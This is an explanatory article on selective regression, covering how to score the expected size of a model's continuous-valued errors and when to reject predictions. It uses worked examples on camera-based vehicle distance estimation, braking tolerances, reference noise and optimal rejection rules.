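# Selective regression: predicting the size of a model's errors and rejecting unreliable continuous outputs

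## Continuous predictions, their errors and the option to reject

Selective regression is the part of machine learning that deals with models that predict a number but may withhold it. An ordinary regression model returns a value (a price, a temperature, a distance) for every input, however poor that value is. A selective model adds a score that estimates the size of the error, and a rule that withholds the prediction when the score is too high. The ability to withhold a prediction and pass the case to a fallback is called a reject option. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the idea back to work by Chow in 1957, but most early research concerned classification. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui, 2020) still described rejection in regression as extremely rare in the literature.

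Take a car with one forward camera and a program that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. Adaptive cruise control acts on that distance directly, and the same number determines when a collision warning sounds or the emergency brakes engage. Production cars get it from radar, laser scanners or pairs of cameras. A single camera is cheaper, but, as Reddy and Liu (2026), in *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, explain, one image does not fix scale: a small object nearby and a large one far off can produce the same pixels. The program therefore needs a real length from somewhere. If it assumes a width $H$ for the vehicle, measures a width of $h$ pixels in the image, and has a camera with a focal length of $f$ pixels, the distance is

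$$D = \frac{fH}{h}.$$

With $f = 1{,}000$ and an assumed width of 1.8 m, a vehicle 60 pixels wide is estimated to be 30 m away. If it is really a van 2.1 m wide, it is 35 m away.

Errors in the pixel measurement also matter, especially at long range. Differentiating the formula gives a distance error of about $D^2/(fH)$ per pixel of mismeasurement, which is 0.5 m at a distance of 30 m and 2 m at 60 m. The survey *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021) gives the same quadratic growth for single cameras and stereo pairs, even with perfect camera calibration. On KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, *Probabilistic Vehicle Reconstruction Using a Multi-Task CNN* (2021) reports a mean position error that rises from around 30 cm for vehicles 5 to 10 m from a stereo camera to more than 76 cm for those beyond 20 m.

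Another family of methods finds the point where the vehicle ahead touches the road and converts its height in the image into a distance, assuming the road is flat. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) reports that a pitch of 2° can cause errors above 10% in these methods at typical following distances. Simple geometry suggests that the errors can be much larger. For a camera 1.5 m above the road, the contact point of a car 20 m ahead lies about 4.3° below the horizontal. If the camera tips 2° nose-down, as it might under hard braking, a method that ignores the pitch estimates the distance as about 37 m.

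Neural networks also have these problems, since they can pick up the same cues. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) pasted a car into road images at different sizes and heights. The depth network could estimate the car's distance when both cues were present, but not when size was the only cue.

### Grading an error

A classifier that labels the vehicle ahead as a truck is right or wrong, but an estimate of the distance to that vehicle is nearly always somewhat wrong. If the true distance is 30 m, an estimate of 30.4 m may do no harm in a situation where 38 m would cause a crash. Someone therefore has to decide which errors are too large before a system can reject anything. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, expresses this difference between classification and regression through a tolerance, the largest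 error that is acceptable for the prediction's intended use. The tolerance is usually zero in classification and above zero in regression. A failure is a prediction whose error exceeds the tolerance, and it is silent if the system accepts the prediction and passes it on without warning.

A second advantage of classifiers is that most of them output a probability for the chosen class by default. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (Nemani, Biggio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 90% probability for a particular bearing fault. Its regression counterpart is a remaining bearing life of 120 ± 15 weeks. A plain regression network outputs only the 120, so the ± 15 has to come from elsewhere, such as an extra output trained to give the variance of the error.

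The residual is the true value minus the predicted one, $y - f(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $f$ now stands for the model. For the van it is +5 m. A negative residual means that the vehicle is closer than estimated, which is the more dangerous direction when the estimate is used to decide whether to brake. Absolute error drops the sign, $|y - f(x)|$, and squared error is $(y - f(x))^2$. The two can rank models differently because squaring gives more weight to large errors. Two errors of 4 m and a pair of 1 m and 7 m have the same mean absolute error, 4 m, but their mean squared errors are 16 and 25 m². Researchers often train on one measure and report the other. For example, *DECADE* (2024), on distance networks for driver assistance, trains with squared error and reports mean absolute error and mean relative error, which divides each error by the true distance.

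Computing a residual requires a true distance, which is available only where someone has measured it by other means. Reddy and Liu derive scale from the regulated height of licence-plate characters, and in their abstract they claim an error below 0.13 m. However, they did not have a controlled distance reference for every frame. In the body of the paper they report how well their separate measurements agree with one another, which does not rule out a shared bias, and they claim no externally verified accuracy.

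### Noise and model error

Suppose that vehicles 60 pixels wide in the image are, equally often, cars 1.68 m wide at 28 m and cars 1.92 m wide at 32 m, and that nothing else in the image tells them apart. The best single prediction under squared error is the average, 30 m, and it is off by 2 m every time. The squared error that remains, 4 m², is the conditional variance: the variance of the true value given the input. Denis and colleagues write the best prediction as $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ and the conditional variance as $\sigma^2(x) = \mathbb{E}[(Y - f^*(X))^2 \mid X = x]$. For any other model $f$, the expected squared error at $x$ has two parts:

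$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - f(x))^2 \mid X = x] = \sigma^2(x) + (f^*(x) - f(x))^2.$$

A model that outputs 33 m for these images has an expected squared error of 4 + 9 = 13 m². The 4 m² is noise, which the literature calls aleatoric or aleatory uncertainty. The other 9 m² is model error, which arises because the model has not learned the best prediction. Epistemic uncertainty refers to this part.

Nemani and colleagues describe noise as irreducible and attribute model uncertainty to limited training data, but both descriptions need qualifying. The noise in the example is irreducible only for this input. It comes from information missing from the image, not from randomness in the cars' distances, so adding a radar reading to the input would remove most of the variance. More data also does not fix every model error. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a model whose form is too simple, such as a straight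 line fitted to a curved relation, will make errors in the same places however much data it gets.

Rejecting some frames helps only because the expected error differs from one frame to the next, and in practice it differs a lot. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, give the example of depth estimation, where richly textured images typically yield confident predictions and featureless surfaces should yield uncertain ones. For the camera in the car, the predicted distance alone gives a rough indication of the error, because the error grows quadratically with distance.

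### Scores, acceptance and selective risk

An error score is any number computed without the true value and used to rank inputs by expected error. In *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) state the usual rule, which is to reject when the score reaches a threshold. They also warn against treating every measure of uncertainty as a measure of error, since a wide prediction interval can accompany a small error, and a narrow one can accompany a large error where the model is systematically wrong. For example, a distance estimator that assumes every vehicle is as wide as a car would give consistent distances for a motorcycle, all of them far too long.

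Two numbers describe what the rule achieves. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the system accepts the input and 0 if it rejects it, and let $\ell$ be the loss, for example squared error. In the definitions of Geifman and El-Yaniv,

$$\text{acceptance rate} = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)\, g(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(X)]}.$$

The acceptance rate is the fraction of inputs that the system answers. The selective risk is the average loss over only those inputs, so the formula divides by the acceptance rate.

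Geifman and El-Yaniv, like much of the literature on selective prediction, call the first quantity "coverage". In work on prediction intervals, such as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), coverage is the probability that a prediction set contains the true value. If a distance estimator answers 80% of frames and gives each answer an interval that contains the true distance 90% of the time, a paper could report either figure as its coverage. Calling the 80% the "acceptance rate" and the 90% the "interval coverage" distinguishes the two.

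Six invented frames show how the pieces fit together. The table lists them from the highest error score to the lowest.

| Frame | True distance (m) | Predicted distance (m) | Residual (m) | Squared error (m²) | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 60 | −8 | 64 | 0.9 |
| B | 40 | 37 | +3 | 9 | 0.7 |
| C | 24 | 30 | −6 | 36 | 0.6 |
| D | 33 | 31 | +2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| E | 18 | 17 | +1 | 1 | 0.2 |
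| F | 11 | 12 | −1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the system accepts all six frames, the squared errors add up to 115 m², a mean of 19.2. Rejecting frame A leaves 51 over five frames, a mean of 10.2. Rejecting B as well leaves 42 over four, a mean of 10.5. The mean rises slightly because B's error is smaller than the 6 m error on frame C, which is still accepted. Rejecting C too lowers the mean to 2.0 over the remaining three frames. A score that rejected C before B would have lowered the mean to 3.75 with only two rejections.

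Plotting these means against the acceptance rate gives the risk-acceptance curve. At the right-hand edge, where the system answers everything, the selective risk is 19.2. As the acceptance rate decreases, the risk drops to 10.2 at five sixths, rises slightly to 10.5 at two thirds, falls to 2.0 at one half and ends at 1.0 for the last two frames. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) describes the usual trade-off, in which a looser threshold accepts more inputs but increases the mean squared error. Denis and colleagues prove this for the ideal rule, which rejects the inputs with the highest conditional variance, but an imperfect score can produce a rise like the one at two thirds.

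The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure. It is 0.5 for a useless ranking and 1 for a perfect one. If the tolerance is 5 m, frames A and C are the failures. The failure has the higher score in seven of the eight pairs of a failure and a non-failure, so the AUROC is 0.875.

Calibration concerns the values of a score, not their order. Among frames that a calibrated model gives a 10% probability of failure, about one in ten should be failures. Adjusting the values does not improve the order. For classifiers, Rabanser (2025) proves in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that recalibration cannot repair a bad ranking if it preserves that ranking.

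### After a rejection

When a distance estimate is withheld, the cruise control needs another source. The obvious choice is a second sensor, provided that it does not fail on the same frames. Reddy and Liu make this argument for their licence-plate method, which fails when the plate is missing, unreadable or turned far off axis. These conditions do not affect a radar, and the plate may still be legible in a tunnel where reflections overwhelm the radar.

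The system can also fall back on a cautious default, as in Rabanser's example of a car in dense fog that slows down or stops safely when its visual input degrades. He also lists using a more powerful model, collecting more data and consulting a human expert. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, assign a fixed penalty to deferring to an expert, which the system should weigh against the squared error it expects from answering. Deferral suits a medical scan that can wait for a radiologist much better than it suits a car, which covers 30 m in one second at 108 km/h.

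Some systems substitute a value when a measurement fails. When Reddy and Liu's program misses the plate, it reuses the last good position for a few frames, and when it cannot read the serial, it uses the national average character height. The program therefore always outputs a distance, but Reddy and Liu estimate that using a single national height can bias that distance by up to about 12% in some states. Unless a higher error score accompanies the substituted value, the braking function cannot treat it differently from a good one.

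Selective risk leaves out what happens after a rejection, because it averages over accepted inputs only. Suppose the system rejects frames A, B and C. Its selective risk is then 2.0 m², whatever the fallback. If the fallback is a radar that is off by 1 m each time, the mean squared error over all six frames is 1.5 m². If it is an old reading that is off by 10 m each time, the mean squared error is 51 m², well above the 19.2 m² of a system that never rejects.

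## Deciding which errors count as failures

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses the definition of failure from the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, under which a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function or cannot perform it "within specified limits". For a distance estimator, the specified limit is the error tolerance. The most defensible way to choose this tolerance is to work out how an error of a given size affects whatever uses the estimate.

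### A tolerance from braking distance

Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Its controller takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 6} = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 \text{ m}$$

to stop. The controller starts to react when the estimated gap reaches 50 m. If the estimate is $e$ metres too long, the true gap at that moment is $50 - e$, so the car stops in time only if $e$ is at most 6.7 m. An underestimate of 6.7 m makes it brake at a true gap of 56.7 m, which costs a little time and comfort. The tolerance is therefore one-sided. Underestimates may still need a limit, because drivers (and the cars behind them) will put up with only so much needless braking, but it can be much looser.

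The 6.7 m tolerance applies only under these conditions. At 10 m/s the car needs 13.3 m to stop and can tolerate an overestimate of up to 36.7 m. If a wet road reduces the braking to 5 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes exactly 50 m, which leaves no room for an overestimate. Above about 21.7 m/s, the car cannot stop in time on a dry road even with a perfect estimate. Rejecting more predictions would not help at those speeds, so the controller has to start braking from further away.

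Whether overestimates or underestimates are more dangerous also depends on the use. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) examine a neural network that estimates how much charge remains in a car's battery. They pay particular attention to underestimates, which can lead to overcharging and which they associate with the most severe hazard, gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment. An overestimate may leave the driver with less range than expected.

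### Absolute, relative and situation-dependent limits

Researchers who build a general-purpose distance model do not know which controller will use it, so they tend to choose a simpler criterion. An absolute tolerance allows errors up to a fixed number of metres, which is easy to explain and suits uses where a metre of error matters equally at every distance. A relative tolerance allows errors up to a fixed fraction of the true distance. This suits a single camera, because a wrong assumption about a vehicle's width causes the same percentage error at every distance. The usual accuracy measure in depth estimation is also relative, with a limit on the ratio between predicted and true depth.

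Each of these simple rules misclassifies some cases. The table shows the results of applying an absolute limit of 5 m, a relative limit of 15% and the 6.7 m limit on overestimates to four invented predictions.

| Situation | True distance (m) | Predicted distance (m) | Absolute limit | Relative limit | Overestimate limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1 | 2 | pass | fail | pass | may hit the parked car |
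| 20 m/s | 42 | 50 | fail | fail | fail | collision |
| 20 m/s | 60 | 50 | fail | fail | pass | brakes 10 m early |
| 20 m/s | 90 | 98 | fail | pass | fail | none yet |

The absolute limit misses the parking error and flags two harmless errors. The relative limit catches the parking error, but at 100 m it would allow an error of 15 m, more than twice the braking margin. The one-sided limit handles early braking correctly but fails in the car park, because it was calculated for a speed of 20 m/s.

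A tolerance that depends on the situation could classify all four rows correctly. Aviation uses alert limits for position error that change with the phase of flight, and some research on trajectory forecasts counts an error only if it would change the car's plan. But the test data must then include the speed, the road condition and the controller's settings for every frame. Two teams with different controllers would also report different failure rates for identical predictions, which makes published results harder to compare.

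The remaining option is to set no limit and grade every error by a loss, such as squared error. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off and makes better use of a small test set, because every prediction adds information, not just the rare failures. However, models with the same average loss can behave very differently. A model that is off by 1 m on every frame has a mean squared error of 1 m², and so does a model that is perfect on 99 frames and off by 10 m on the hundredth. With the controller above, at 20 m/s, the 1 m errors are harmless but the 10 m error can cause a crash.

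### How the tolerance changes what to reject

Suppose the system must reject one of two inputs. On input A, the error follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 m. On input B, the error has a standard deviation of only 0.5 m in 99% of cases, but in the other 1% it is 30 m, perhaps because the program has measured the wrong vehicle. Different measures disagree about which input is worse:

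| Measure | Input A | Input B | Worse input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the error | 4 m² | 9.2 m² | B |
| Mean absolute error | 1.6 m | 0.7 m | A |
| Probability of an error above 3 m | 13% | 1% | A |
| Probability of an error above 6.7 m | 0.09% | 1% | B |

With a 3 m tolerance, a system that rejects the input with the higher variance, B, keeps A, which fails 13 times as often. The two inputs fail equally often at a tolerance of about 5.2 m, and above that B fails more often. An error score that works well for one tolerance can therefore be wrong for another, even if the model and its errors stay the same.

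A probability of failure treats an error of 3.1 m and one of 30 m as equally bad. That is reasonable for a machined part that either fits or goes to scrap, but not for braking. If the controller overestimates the gap by $e$ metres, where $e$ is between 6.7 and 40, the car has $40 - e$ metres left to brake after its reaction time, and it hits the obstacle at a speed $u$ given by

$$u^2 = 20^2 - 2 \times 6 \times (40 - e) = 12e - 80.$$

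An overestimate of 7 m leads to an impact at 2 m/s, about walking pace. An overestimate of 30 m leads to one at 16.7 m/s (60 km/h). The collision energy is proportional to $u^2$, so it increases linearly with the overestimate, from zero at the tolerance until it levels off at 40 m, where the car hits the obstacle before it begins to brake.

If energy is a fair measure of harm, the system should compare inputs by how far their overestimates exceed 6.7 m on average, counting all other errors as zero. This average is less than a millimetre for A and 23 cm for B, assuming that B's 30 m error is an overestimate. The system should therefore reject B, even though its answers are excellent 99% of the time. Variance also selects B, but it would do so even if the 30 m error were an underestimate that merely caused early braking.

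When harm grows with the size of the error, the decision to reject a prediction should be based on expected harm, and the probability of failure is only a substitute for it. Many projects cannot write down a harm function this neat. A reasonable compromise is to set two tolerances, a tight one for errors that are a nuisance and a loose one for errors that are dangerous, and to report the failure rate for each.

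### Fixed limits in a driving experiment

Which scenes count as failures depends heavily on the limits chosen. In an early attempt to learn failures of this kind, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a network to predict a human driver's speed and steering-wheel angle from front-camera video, then trained a second network to predict where the first would fail. They labelled a scene hazardous if either prediction differed from the human's value by more than a fixed limit at any moment in the next two seconds. They tried three pairs of limits (2 km/h and 5°, 3 km/h and 7°, 5 km/h and 10°) and trained a separate failure predictor for each.

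Hecker and colleagues tested the predictors by handing the scenes with the highest predicted risk to a human driver and comparing the result with handovers at regular intervals. When the human drove 25% of the time, risk-based handovers improved safety over regular ones by 19% with the tightest error limits, 65% with the middle ones and 154% with the loosest. The researchers suggest that noise in the recordings of small manoeuvres may have had too much influence under the tightest limits.

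The same pattern could arise simply because tight tolerances label more scenes as hazardous. If half of all scenes are hazardous, a human who takes over 10% of the driving can remove at most a fifth of them, however good the predictor is, but could remove all of them if only one scene in ten is hazardous. Gains measured at different tolerances are therefore not directly comparable.

The labels are also only weakly related to danger. The driving model was more likely to fail at intersections, partly because it did not know where the driver was going. A safe left turn could count as a failure if the human turned right. The fixed angle threshold also ignores speed. A 5° steering-wheel error held for one second moves the car sideways by about 1 m at 30 m/s but only 3 cm at 5 m/s, assuming a simple geometric model with a 15:1 steering ratio, a 2.7 m wheelbase and no tyre slip.

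### Noise in the reference and errors near the limit

Reference values are measurements too, so the noise that Hecker and colleagues suspected is a general problem. Suppose the reference distances have normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. A perfect model would then appear to fail on 4.6% of frames with a tolerance of 1 m, and on 32% with a tolerance of 0.5 m.

Noise in the reference can make a good error score look useless. Suppose the model has very large errors on 1% of frames and is otherwise perfect. With the 1 m tolerance, about 5.5% of frames are labelled failures, and fewer than one in five of those labels are correct. A score that ranks every real failure above all other frames, but has no information about the noise, would have an AUROC of only about 0.59. With a tolerance of 3 m, which is six standard deviations of the noise, there are almost no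 false labels, and the same score has an AUROC close to 1.

Timing errors can do similar damage. If the car closes on an obstacle at 20 m/s and the reference clock is 50 ms off, the reference distance is wrong by 1 m. A team should therefore measure how far two independent references disagree before choosing a tolerance. If the application needs a tolerance close to that disagreement, the team needs a better reference, because a looser tolerance would accept errors too large for the application.

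Even with a perfect reference, a hard limit can classify two nearly equal errors differently. On input A, about 13% of errors exceed the 3 m tolerance. Lowering the tolerance to 2.5 m raises A's failure rate to 21%, and raising it to 3.5 m lowers the rate to 8%. B's failure rate is 1% at all three tolerances. Reporting the failure rate at several tolerances shows how much a model's failure rate depends on the limit chosen.

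Noise makes these borderline labels close to arbitrary. With the same 0.5 m of reference noise and a 3 m tolerance, a true error of 2.8 m is labelled a failure about a third of the time. When training a failure predictor, it may help to leave out or down-weight cases near the limit. Leaving them out of the test set would overstate the predictor's performance, because the deployed system will still encounter them.

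### What standards and guidance require

ISO's automotive specification for AI components, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), does not set a numerical limit on acceptable error. Its scope includes the risk from "output insufficiencies" of AI elements, and it has sections on classifying errors by their safety impact and on designing metrics and thresholds. But according to its introduction, AI applications vary too much, and change too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers have to build a safety argument for their own project, and other standards for the whole vehicle cover the hazard analysis that would supply a tolerance.

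*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what the specification recommends as a basis for AI safety requirements, including the functional requirements, the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, the definition of its input space, and shortcomings discovered in operation. A braking calculation like the one above fits into this process because it turns a requirement on the vehicle (stop before the obstacle) into a requirement on the distance estimate.

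*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes others have already derived target metrics and error rates from the acceptable risk for the vehicle. No such derivation is available for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but can ask the driver to take over. For a continuous output such as a distance estimate, someone must also choose a tolerance before an error rate can be defined.

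Aviation has the same difficulty. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) acknowledges that the conventional method of passing requirements down from the system to its parts may not fully describe the behaviour of a learned component. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* leaves the acceptable level of information-security risk to the certification rules for each product. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives performance requirements for learned models in aircraft from safety considerations.

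In the battery study, Skoglund and colleagues apply ISO/PAS 8800 together with ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars. They identify which direction of error is dangerous and propose a simple monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block the network's output before the battery overheats, which is the worst outcome. They do not state how many percentage points of error in the charge estimate would be acceptable, so their test results cannot yield a failure rate.

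### Errors that last

A tolerance for single frames also does not account for how long an error lasts. Suppose the braking controller receives 20 estimates a second, so that the car moves 1 m between frames. If one frame overestimates the gap by 30 m just as the car reaches the 50 m mark, the next frame corrects it and the car brakes 1 m late. The car can still stop in time after six such frames in a row, since it would brake at 44 m. After a seventh, it would brake at 43 m, which is too late. A steady overestimate of 7 m also causes a collision, although each error is less than a quarter as large. For this controller, a failure is an overestimate of more than 6.7 m that lasts for at least seven frames around the braking point.

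Under that definition, a steady overestimate of 5 m is harmless however long it lasts. But a persistent error can do harm when a system adds up its measurements or compares successive ones. Skoglund and colleagues describe a traditional way to estimate battery charge, which is to keep count of the charge flowing in and out. If the current sensor reads 0.1 A too high, the count will be off by 1 Ah after ten hours, a third of the capacity of a 3 Ah cell. If the error in a distance estimate drifts by 0.1 m per frame, it takes 20 frames to reach 2 m, but a program that calculates the closing speed from those distances is wrong by 2 m/s from the start.

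ISO 26262 lists constant offsets and signals stuck at a plausible value among typical sensor failures, and Skoglund and colleagues apply that list to their charge estimator. Each reading from a stuck sensor can look normal by itself. They fixed single bits in the recorded voltage, current or temperature for an entire discharge. Faults in the voltage changed the estimates most. With one particular bit stuck at 1, the effect was large only below about 44% charge, so a test on a nearly full battery would have missed it. They compared the estimates with the network's output on clean data, which measures sensitivity to the fault, not the error in the charge estimate.

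Hecker and colleagues treat duration in the opposite way to the braking rule. Their two-second labels mark a scene as hazardous if the error exceeds the limit at any one moment. They sampled four times a second, so each label covers nine moments. If each moment had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the limit, 37% of scenes would be labelled hazardous. Real errors tend to come in runs, which lowers that figure but also makes frame counts misleading. Twenty consecutive frames with the same error are one event for the driver, so counting them as 20 independent failures overstates the evidence.

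## Which inputs an ideal rule would reject

An ideal rule compares the cost of withholding a prediction with the expected loss from answering. Denis and colleagues derive the rule for squared error. They charge a price $\lambda$ for each rejection, in the same unit as the squared error, so a price of 6 m² makes a rejection as bad as an error of about 2.4 m. If $g(x)$ is 1 for accepted inputs and 0 for rejected ones, the average cost is

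$$\mathbb{E}[(Y - f(X))^2\, g(X)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{P}(g(X) = 0).$$

Splitting the squared error into noise and model error turns this into

$$\lambda + \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\sigma^2(X) + (f^*(X) - f(X))^2 - \lambda\big)\, g(X)\big].$$

The model error is never negative, so the best choice of $f$ is the conditional mean $f^*$, which makes it zero. Accepting an input rather than rejecting it then changes the loss by $\sigma^2(x) - \lambda$, so the system should accept the input if its conditional variance $\sigma^2(x)$ is at most $\lambda$ and reject it otherwise.

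Suppose four inputs are equally common, with conditional variances of 1, 4, 9 and 25, and the penalty for rejecting an input is 6. The ideal system answers the first two and rejects the others, for an average loss of (1 + 4 + 6 + 6)/4 = 4.25. Answering all four would give an average loss of 9.75.

### Budgets and targets

The penalty for rejecting an input can be hard to set. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that the penalties for errors and rejections may be in different units. Denis and colleagues add that a fixed penalty does not control how often the system rejects. A hospital, for example, might know only that its radiologists have time for 20% of the scans.

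The task is then to minimise the selective risk while rejecting at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. Denis and colleagues prove that the same rule is optimal, with the price replaced by

$$\lambda_\varepsilon = F_{\sigma^2}^{-1}(1 - \varepsilon),$$

where $F_{\sigma^2}$ is the cumulative distribution function of the conditional variance. For a 20% budget, $\lambda_\varepsilon$ is the 80th percentile of the variance, so the system rejects the fifth of inputs with the highest variance.

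The proof assumes that the variance has a continuous distribution, which is not true in the four-input example. A 40% rejection budget is enough to reject every input with variance 25, but only some of those with variance 9. Franc and colleagues solve this by randomly choosing which inputs to accept at the threshold. Here the system would accept each input with variance 9 with probability 0.4, giving a selective risk of about 3.6, compared with 4.7 if it rejected only the inputs with variance 25.

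A team can also set a maximum selective risk and accept as many inputs as possible. Franc and colleagues show that a threshold rule is optimal here too, but the threshold is generally higher than the target risk. With a target of 5, accepting the first three inputs gives a selective risk of 4.7, so the system can also accept 5% of those with variance 25 and answer 76% of inputs in total. Rejecting every input with variance above 5 would lower the selective risk to 2.5, but the system would answer only 50% of inputs. The optimal rule in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026), which concerns guarantees on accepted risk, likewise accepts every input whose expected loss is at or below the target.

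### Estimating the rule from data

Nobody knows the true conditional variance, so Denis and colleagues use a plug-in procedure, which replaces the unknown quantities with estimates:

1. Fit a regression model $\hat f$ to labelled data.
2. Calculate its squared residuals, and fit a second model that predicts them from the input. The output of this model is the estimated variance.
3. Apply the second model to $N$ unlabelled inputs, and set the threshold at the $1 - \varepsilon$ quantile of its outputs.

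The third step needs no true values, so a carmaker could use ordinary driving footage. The first two steps can use any regression method. A neural network that outputs a variance alongside its prediction could replace the second model. Schneider and colleagues state the rule in that form, with the predicted variance in place of the true one.

The average gap between the actual rejection rate and $\varepsilon$ is at most a constant times $N^{-1/2}$. With a 20% budget, the typical gap is about 4 percentage points for 100 unlabelled inputs and 0.4 points for 10,000. The bound holds even if the variance estimate is useless, because the threshold is a quantile of whatever scores the second model produces. A system that rejected inputs at random could meet the budget just as well. The bound requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. If fog becomes more common,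 the system may reject far more than 20%.

To measure how much worse a real system is than the ideal one, Denis and colleagues calculate its excess risk, the difference in average cost at the price $\lambda_\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f^*(X) - f(X))^2\, g(X)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[|\sigma^2(X) - \lambda_\varepsilon|\, \mathbb{1}\{g(X) \neq g^*(X)\}\big].$$

The first term is the model error on accepted inputs. The second is the loss from wrong decisions, where $g^*$ is the ideal rule. With a threshold of 6, wrongly accepting an input increases the loss by 3 if its variance is 9 and by 19 if its variance is 25. A rough variance estimate can therefore be good enough if it keeps very noisy inputs above the threshold.

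Both terms can shrink slowly when the input has many features. For a nearest-neighbour model, which averages the most similar training examples, the bound on the first term falls as $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples and $d$ is the number of features, so with eight features, halving the bound requires 32 times as much data.

Denis and colleagues tested the procedure on two small public datasets. On 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, rejecting half the inputs halved the mean squared error of a random forest. On 546 measurements of how toxic chemicals are to fish, the error of a support vector machine did not fall steadily as more inputs were rejected. The researchers suspected that a poor variance estimate was the cause. When they kept the support vector machine's predictions but estimated the variance with a random forest, the error decreased as expected.

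### Allowing for a poor variance estimate

The plug-in rule treats the estimated variance as exact. If there are few similar training examples, an input with a true variance of 9 can easily get an estimate below 6. *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (Noskov, Fishkov and Panov, 2023) tests the hypothesis that an input's variance is at least the rejection penalty, $\sigma^2(x) \geq \lambda$, and accepts the input only if the data rule this out at a chosen significance level $\beta$.

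For normally distributed noise, a variance estimated from $m$ similar examples has a relative standard error of about $\sqrt{2/m}$. At the 5% level, the test then amounts to requiring

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) \leq \lambda\left(1 - 1.645\sqrt{2/m}\right).$$

If the penalty for rejecting an input is 6, the system accepts the input only if the estimate is at most 5.0 when $m$ is 200, or at most 4.0 when $m$ is 50. With five or fewer examples, the limit is negative, so the system rejects the input whatever the estimate. Noskov and colleagues use weighted averages of the training data, so in their version $m$ is an effective number of examples that depends on how densely the data surround $x$.

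Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 removes the margin and recovers the plug-in rule. Lower values lead to fewer wrong acceptances but more wrong rejections. Noskov and colleagues also used the airfoil data, split so that many test inputs came from a range of wing angles that was rare in training. Stricter tests gave lower errors at the same acceptance rate, but the system could not reach high acceptance rates because it always rejects inputs in regions with too little data.

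### When the model is biased

The variance rule is optimal only if the system predicts the conditional mean. Suppose the model is fixed and its prediction for the first input differs from the conditional mean by 3, while its other three predictions equal their conditional means. The penalty for rejecting an input is still 6.

| Input | Conditional variance | Bias | Expected squared error | Variance rule | Expected-loss rule |
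|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | accept | reject |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | accept | accept |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | reject | reject |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 25 | reject | reject |

The variance rule accepts the first input because its noise is low, and incurs a loss of 10 instead of 6. Its average loss is 6.5, compared with 5.5 for a rule that thresholds the expected squared error. A system with a fixed, imperfect predictor should decide which inputs to reject using that predictor's expected loss, which includes both noise and model error.

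Franc and colleagues prove that an ideal rule rejects the inputs with the highest expected loss. Their result holds for any fixed classifier and any loss, whether the team sets a penalty for each rejection, a limit on the rejection rate or a target risk. Their proofs assume a finite set of labels, but the same reasoning applies to regression. If a system accepts an input with an expected loss of 10 and rejects an equally common one with an expected loss of 4, swapping the two decisions lowers the selective risk without changing the acceptance rate. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) states the result for a general loss. It also proves that extra information, such as a second sensor's reading, can never raise the ideal rule's selective risk at a given acceptance rate.

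The plug-in procedure already partly corrects for bias. At a given input, the average squared residual is the conditional variance plus the squared bias, so the second model estimates the expected loss, even though Denis and colleagues call its output a variance. The correction works only if the residuals used to fit the second model resemble those on new inputs. Denis and colleagues fit both models to the same labelled data, and a flexible model can have small residuals on its training examples even in regions where it will make large errors on new inputs. Fitting the second model to residuals from held-out data avoids this problem.

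### Other losses

Under absolute loss, the best prediction is the conditional median. The ideal system accepts an input when the mean absolute deviation from that median is at most the penalty for rejecting it. This penalty is now in metres instead of square metres.

If only failures count, the loss is 1 when the error exceeds the tolerance $t$ and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the exceedance probability,

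$$\mathbb{P}(|Y - f(X)| > t \mid X = x).$$

A rejection penalty of 0.05 means that one failure is as bad as 20 rejections, so the system should reject inputs with an exceedance probability above 5%.

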